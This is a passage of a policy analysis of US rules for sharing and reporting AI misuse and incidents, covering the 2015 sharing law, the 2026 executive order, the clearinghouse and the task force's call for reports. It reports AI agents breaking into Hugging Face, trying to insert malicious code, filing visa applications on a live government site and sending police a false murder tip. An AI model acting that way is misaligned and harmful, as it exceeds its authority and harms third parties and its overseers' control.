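Companies that share information about attacks worry that customers will sue them, competitors will obtain the details, or a regulator will use the information against them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, called the 2015 sharing law below, was meant to remove those worries. According to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025), it set up a voluntary process for sharing "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. The law explicitly creates no duty to share.

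A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat. Examples in the statute include suspicious scanning of a network, a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, and the harm an incident has caused. The definition also includes any other attribute of a "cybersecurity threat", as long as no other law forbids disclosing it. A cybersecurity threat is an action that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security of an information system or the data it holds.

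The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) listed the main protections: limits on liability, an exemption from public records requests, an exemption from antitrust law, and restrictions on how regulators use what companies share. A company also keeps its legal privilege over what it shares, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. The law authorizes this sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which largely removes the kind of conflict with the Stored Communications Act that the cloud rule faced.

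To qualify for the protections, the company must share for a cybersecurity purpose and first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. If it shares with the federal government, it generally has to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security to be protected from lawsuits.

### Whether a report on a malicious user would qualify

The 2015 law does not mention AI models, so its protection depends on what the user was trying to do. The likely results for four cases are as follows.

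| What the developer detects | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A user writes malicious software with the model and attacks a hospital's network | Very likely | The software and server addresses describe a threat to an information system |
| A user tries to steal the model's weights | Very likely | The target is the developer's own system |
| A user finds wording that gets past the model's refusals | Doubtful | The law covers ways of defeating a "security control", meaning one that protects an information system or its data |
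| A user asks for help growing a dangerous pathogen | No | No information system is under threat |

In the hospital case, the developer could probably include the attacker's account details, since they are directly related to the threat. Getting past a model's refusals is harder to classify, because a refusal usually protects people outside the system rather than the system itself. The statute also excludes conduct that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service", which may be all that a user does by extracting forbidden text.

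The pathogen case shows a gap in the 2015 law. Officials can use a properly shared indicator to respond to a threat from a weapon of mass destruction, but the information must first qualify as a cyber threat indicator. A developer could still call the FBI about the user, but it would do so without the law's protection and would need to check its privacy obligations first.

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, relayed similar concerns from experts. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the experts saw uncertainty over liability as a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. The GAO added that AI-specific threats are hard to report because the law predates generative AI, and it included long-term liability protection among its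 policy options.

### Two lapses and a December deadline

Congress originally gave the law ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025. The bill that reopened the federal government on November 12 revived it until January 30, 2026. It lapsed again for three days, until Trump signed a spending act on February 3 that extended it to September 30. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the next extension, to December 11, 2026. That deadline still stood as of December 5.

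Congress made the February extension retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that had shared during the gaps could therefore claim protection afterwards, though in October 2025 they could not have known Congress would do this.

The dispute in Congress is mostly about free speech. Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on it, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul believes that the agency CISA used its work on disinformation to pressure social media companies. The Biden administration denied that this work had infringed on free speech. Trump's own cyber officials have asked Congress for a simple extension, according to Starks's *Business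 groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026). The House put a ten-year renewal in its version of the annual defense bill, but the Senate's version has none.

Experts disagree about how much the uncertainty has mattered. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, argued that repeated lapses and short extensions were undermining the certainty companies need. In August 2025, Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that share threat data, had also warned against letting the law expire (Daniel, 2025, *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015*). But Bureaucracy Times noted that by October 2026 Daniel had not seen much change in sharing, despite the lack of a long-term extension. Established partners may have kept sharing because they expected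 Congress to renew the law. A new center has no existing sharing habits to rely on, so its prospective members may care more about the legal position.

### The AI-ISAC since July 2025

In February 2026, about seven months after the Action Plan, the center was still at the planning stage. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Nick Andersen, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, told reporters a draft memo on how to set it up was "working its way through" the agencies involved. The agencies were considering "a couple of different options", and there was no timeline. Andersen wanted to design the center well enough that AI companies would not feel the need to build their own parallel group.

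That concern shows how much a voluntary center depends on companies' willingness to take part. CISA was also trying to rebuild its depleted staff at the time. As of early December 2026, the AI-ISAC seems to remain a proposal that has not publicly launched. The White House has meanwhile announced a separate AI cybersecurity clearinghouse.

### The arguments for and against voluntary sharing

Supporters of voluntary sharing argue that companies speak more freely to people who cannot punish them. The 2015 law reflects this view by limiting how regulators can use the information companies share. In a November 2026 letter that Starks quoted, 35 business groups wrote that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders have to share information just as fast. A company can send a warning within hours if it does not first have to work out whether a regulation covers the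 case.

Mandatory reporting has been slow to arrive. In 2022 Congress ordered CISA to write a rule requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline, and the rule was still under White House review in late November 2026, Bureaucracy Times reported. The AI-ISAC has also been slow, even though it needed no regulation, so compulsion cannot explain all of the delay.

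Voluntary sharing is also less work for companies. The cloud rule would have made providers check many customers who had done nothing wrong, whereas a company shares information with the center only when it has found something worth passing on.

Some evidence suggests that AI developers will report incidents voluntarily. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had caught hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations. It had closed their accounts, warned affected organizations, and informed the authorities. But Anthropic decided what to disclose and when. Nobody outside the industry can tell how many similar cases developers have not disclosed, and a company that expects embarrassment or lawsuits has a reason to stay quiet.

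Critics had made this complaint about earlier voluntary security commitments, which some saw as a "pinky promise" in place of regulation, according to CyberScoop. Experience with the 2015 law gives them some support. Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the department's automated system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that the number of participants had dropped by more than half. CISA attributed most of the fall in indicators to a single federal agency that had stopped contributing, so the figure is weak evidence about whether companies were hiding things. It does show that a voluntary system can depend heavily on one participant that is free to leave.

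## Federal requests for incident reports in 2026

The White House returned to the subject in April 2026, after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with strong hacking ability. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported that President Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, planned to ask Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the model. By early May, the administration was considering having the Pentagon safety-test models used by federal, state and local governments, according to *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026). It was also weighing an order to vet all new models before release. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026), citing the New York Times, reported that some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them. In June, Trump signed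 a measure close to this proposal.

Models under test then began reaching systems outside their developers' control. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Agents also tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a study by the AI governance think tank GovAI. In late September, Anthropic discovered several incidents of its own. One of its test models had filed 20 visa applications on the State Department's live website, none of which the department processed. Another had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

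Mythos raised concerns about how people might misuse a model. The later incidents, which involved no malicious user, prompted the White House to ask companies for reports.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, told agencies to strengthen their own networks and work with AI companies on security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order also called for the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop a classified test of new models' hacking ability. A model that met the test's criteria would count as a "covered frontier model", and its developer could volunteer to give the government 30 days to examine it before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

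A test of what a model can do avoids the main weakness of the 2023 order's compute thresholds, which could miss a small but dangerous model. But this test measures only hacking ability, so it could miss a model that is poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon. Because the test is classified, outsiders also cannot check how officials apply it.

Officials could learn more from thirty days of access to a model than from a company's summary of its own tests, because they can probe the model themselves. The access would not show them how customers used the model after its release.

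The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* stressed that the order authorizes no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting. That clause would not rule out a duty to report, which is none of these, but the order did not create one. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could miss important models if major developers declined to take part or if officials defined covered models too narrowly. Thirty days might also be too short to find the risks.

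The administration was still willing to compel developers to act. In June it forced Anthropic to disable a new model over security concerns, which Sy and Hudgins called unprecedented in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. After that, other developers might well hesitate to decline a voluntary review.

### The Treasury's clearinghouse

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse launched in July. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The White House described its purpose as finding and fixing software vulnerabilities "at scale".

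The clearinghouse is separate from the AI-ISAC, the threat-sharing center that the 2025 Action Plan proposed. Homeland Security was to run the AI-ISAC and focus it on threats to AI security. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, which concentrates on software flaws, including flaws in software that has no AI in it. For example, a model might be the first to find a flaw in a bank's payment system.

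A vulnerability report describes a defect in code and need not mention any person. If a developer caught a customer using its model to look for flaws in hospital software, it could report the flaws to the clearinghouse without mentioning the customer. The Congressional Research Service described the clearinghouse more broadly, as a place to centralize information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. Under that description, the clearinghouse would also welcome details about attackers, but companies would still choose whether to send them.

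Funding was also uncertain, since the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The Congressional Research Service also warned that federal systems holding sensitive model details and threat data could attract attackers. Critics had raised a similar concern about the records that Commerce's 2024 rules would have created.

### The unpublished framework and the September accord

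Agencies had until August 1 to work out the details of the voluntary review. The White House circulated a draft framework and took companies' edits. It presented the final version at a meeting in early August but did not let companies photograph or scan it, so participants were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to trusting companies to know when they were building one.

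Axios reported in September that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that models cause before release. The Hugging Face breach was one such incident. The framework may have provided a confidential channel, but companies could hardly follow detailed reporting instructions from memory. Congress had also passed no law defining an incident or assigning anyone to investigate it. California and New York had incident-reporting laws, but California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold.

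On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord was voluntary and set no dates, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On the same day, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made review mandatory.

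### The October call and its legal force

In early October the White House launched the Super Intelligence Force, its AI task force. The name reflects Trump's instruction that agencies use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management.

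On October 9, Anthropic told the task force about the incidents it had found. The leaders responded the same day with a statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. They called this "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation".

News reports differed on whether the statement made reporting mandatory. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the statement in full and presented it as the end of an approach that had been "voluntary at least in name". *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) also described a requirement. Both noted that the task force had specified no penalties. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said more cautiously that the task force was "telling" companies to report,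 in a rare effort to exert more power over them. Seven weeks later, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

The statement's text supports the cautious reading. It cites no statute or regulation and sets no penalty, and its only deadline is "immediately". The nearest thing to a legal basis is a reference to a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading AI companies, apparently the September accord. Its six signatories had joined voluntarily. Microsoft and Amazon had not signed it, yet the task force addressed "all companies".

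A press statement, like an executive order with no statute behind it, cannot bind a private company. The task force's leaders had other means of pressure. For example, Ferguson's agency can order companies to file reports under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, but the statement invoked neither that power nor section 705 of the Defense Production Act. A company that ignored the call would have displeased powerful officials but would not have violated any law the statement named.

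The leaders also left the meaning of "immediately" unclear. An Anthropic model sent the false tip to Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, about two weeks at most after discovering it but more than two months after the event. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that police criticized the company for taking so long to detect and report it. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, but if "immediately" is measured only from discovery, a company that monitors its models poorly can report an incident months after it happened and still comply.

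### From the October meeting to the December deadlines

The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

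Michael was given the job of building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Citing Bloomberg's report of a White House account, Stan adds that the officials discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. This is further evidence that the statement six days earlier had not created a legal duty.

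The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and find the cause of a failure, then strengthen their controls before restarting the system. The guidance also provides channels for voluntarily reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

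In November the task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent.

On December 3, officials met the six signatories and agreed on dates for the September commitments. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. The controls are meant to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

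None of the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) is for reporting incidents to the government. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges are still voluntary. An auditor might uncover an incident that a company missed, but the pledges do not include telling federal officials about it.

### The 2026 requests and the 2023 duties

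The 2023 duties applied to few companies but had a statute behind them. The October call was much broader and had none.

| | 2023 duties | June 2026 order | October 2026 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models, and owners of clusters, above the compute thresholds | Developers that volunteer | All AI companies |
| What | Training plans, security measures, test results and large clusters | Early access to covered models; software vulnerabilities | "Incidents", without a definition |
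| When | On an ongoing basis | Access for 30 days before release to trusted partners | "Immediately" |
| Legal power | Defense Production Act, section 705 | No power to compel; participation is voluntary | None named |
| Penalty | Fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both | None for declining | None named |

The 2023 reporting requirements did not cover incidents, so they probably would not have revealed the visa applications. The October call did cover the episode, but Anthropic had already reported it. The government has not yet shown how it would respond to a company that did not disclose a similar incident.

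### Liability protection and compulsion

Hoefer explained why companies might want legal protection before they report. A useful report describes what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew, and which safeguards fell short. Other developers could use these facts to prevent similar incidents, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them against the company. Without protection, a company's lawyers have good reason to keep its reports short and vague.

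The November proposal would solve only part of this problem. Federal agencies can be lenient with companies that report, but they cannot stop a customer or an injured bystander from suing. Blocking those lawsuits would take an act of Congress similar to the 2015 sharing law.

Liability protection could let a company escape punishment for carelessness by filing a report, but careful drafting can limit this risk. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, but the waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could reward prompt reports and leave reckless conduct punishable.

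Supporters of mandatory reporting can point out that, according to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies' own disclosures, and the companies that AI agents had broken into. A hacked company will usually notice eventually, but nobody outside the developer may ever hear of a near miss. GovAI's evidence also suggests that a mandate alone is not enough, because several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. OpenAI notified European Union authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

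The administration has mostly argued that regulation would burden innovators and that government should work with them as partners. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, took a middle position, arguing that self-regulation could be effective but that safety and public trust also required government involvement. Anthropic's disclosure is some evidence for this view, since the company came forward before the task force demanded reports. As with its 2025 disclosure, however, other companies may have stayed silent.

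Congress could require companies to report AI incidents and protect those that do, as it did for cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies in a 2022 law that bars regulators from punishing a company based on its report alone. This seems more promising than the October call, which demanded candor from companies but neither protected them nor gave officials a way to enforce the demand.

### Whether the planned system would cover misuse

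Of the 2026 requests, Michael's planned list of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues" is the closest to a request for misuse reports. In a jailbreak, someone, usually a user, gets a model past its refusals. If a customer jailbreaks a model and obtains instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, the developer would have something to report under this system.

Jailbreaks and misuse overlap only partly. A researcher who finds a jailbreak and tells the developer has done nothing malicious, but the jailbreak might still be reportable under the system. A fraudster who asks a model for a polite email from a bank may not need a jailbreak, because the request looks innocent. That case would count only if "other issues" includes it. "Hacks" is just as ambiguous and could mean attacks on AI companies, attacks that models carry out on their own, or attacks by customers who use a model as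 a tool.

The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer explained that actions directed by an adversary do not count, so the definition excludes cases in which a user uses a model maliciously. Hoefer read the task force's remit as broader, covering both jailbreaks and models that act on their own.

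The system would therefore probably collect some misuse reports, but by early December the task force had not published a definition or a form, and it had identified no legal power to make companies use the system. It is also unclear whether a developer would have to name the user. A report could describe the wording of a jailbreak, which would help other developers block it, without identifying the account that used it. Privacy law might give a company reason to leave the account out, since a request from the task force is not a subpoena.

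Federal prosecutors have shown more interest in users. In November the Justice Department launched a Super Intelligence Task Force to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad" (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). Executive Order 14409 had already directed the department to prioritize cybercrimes committed with AI. Prosecutors can subpoena a developer's records, but they first need some reason to suspect a crime, and the developer may be the only one with information that would give them that reason.
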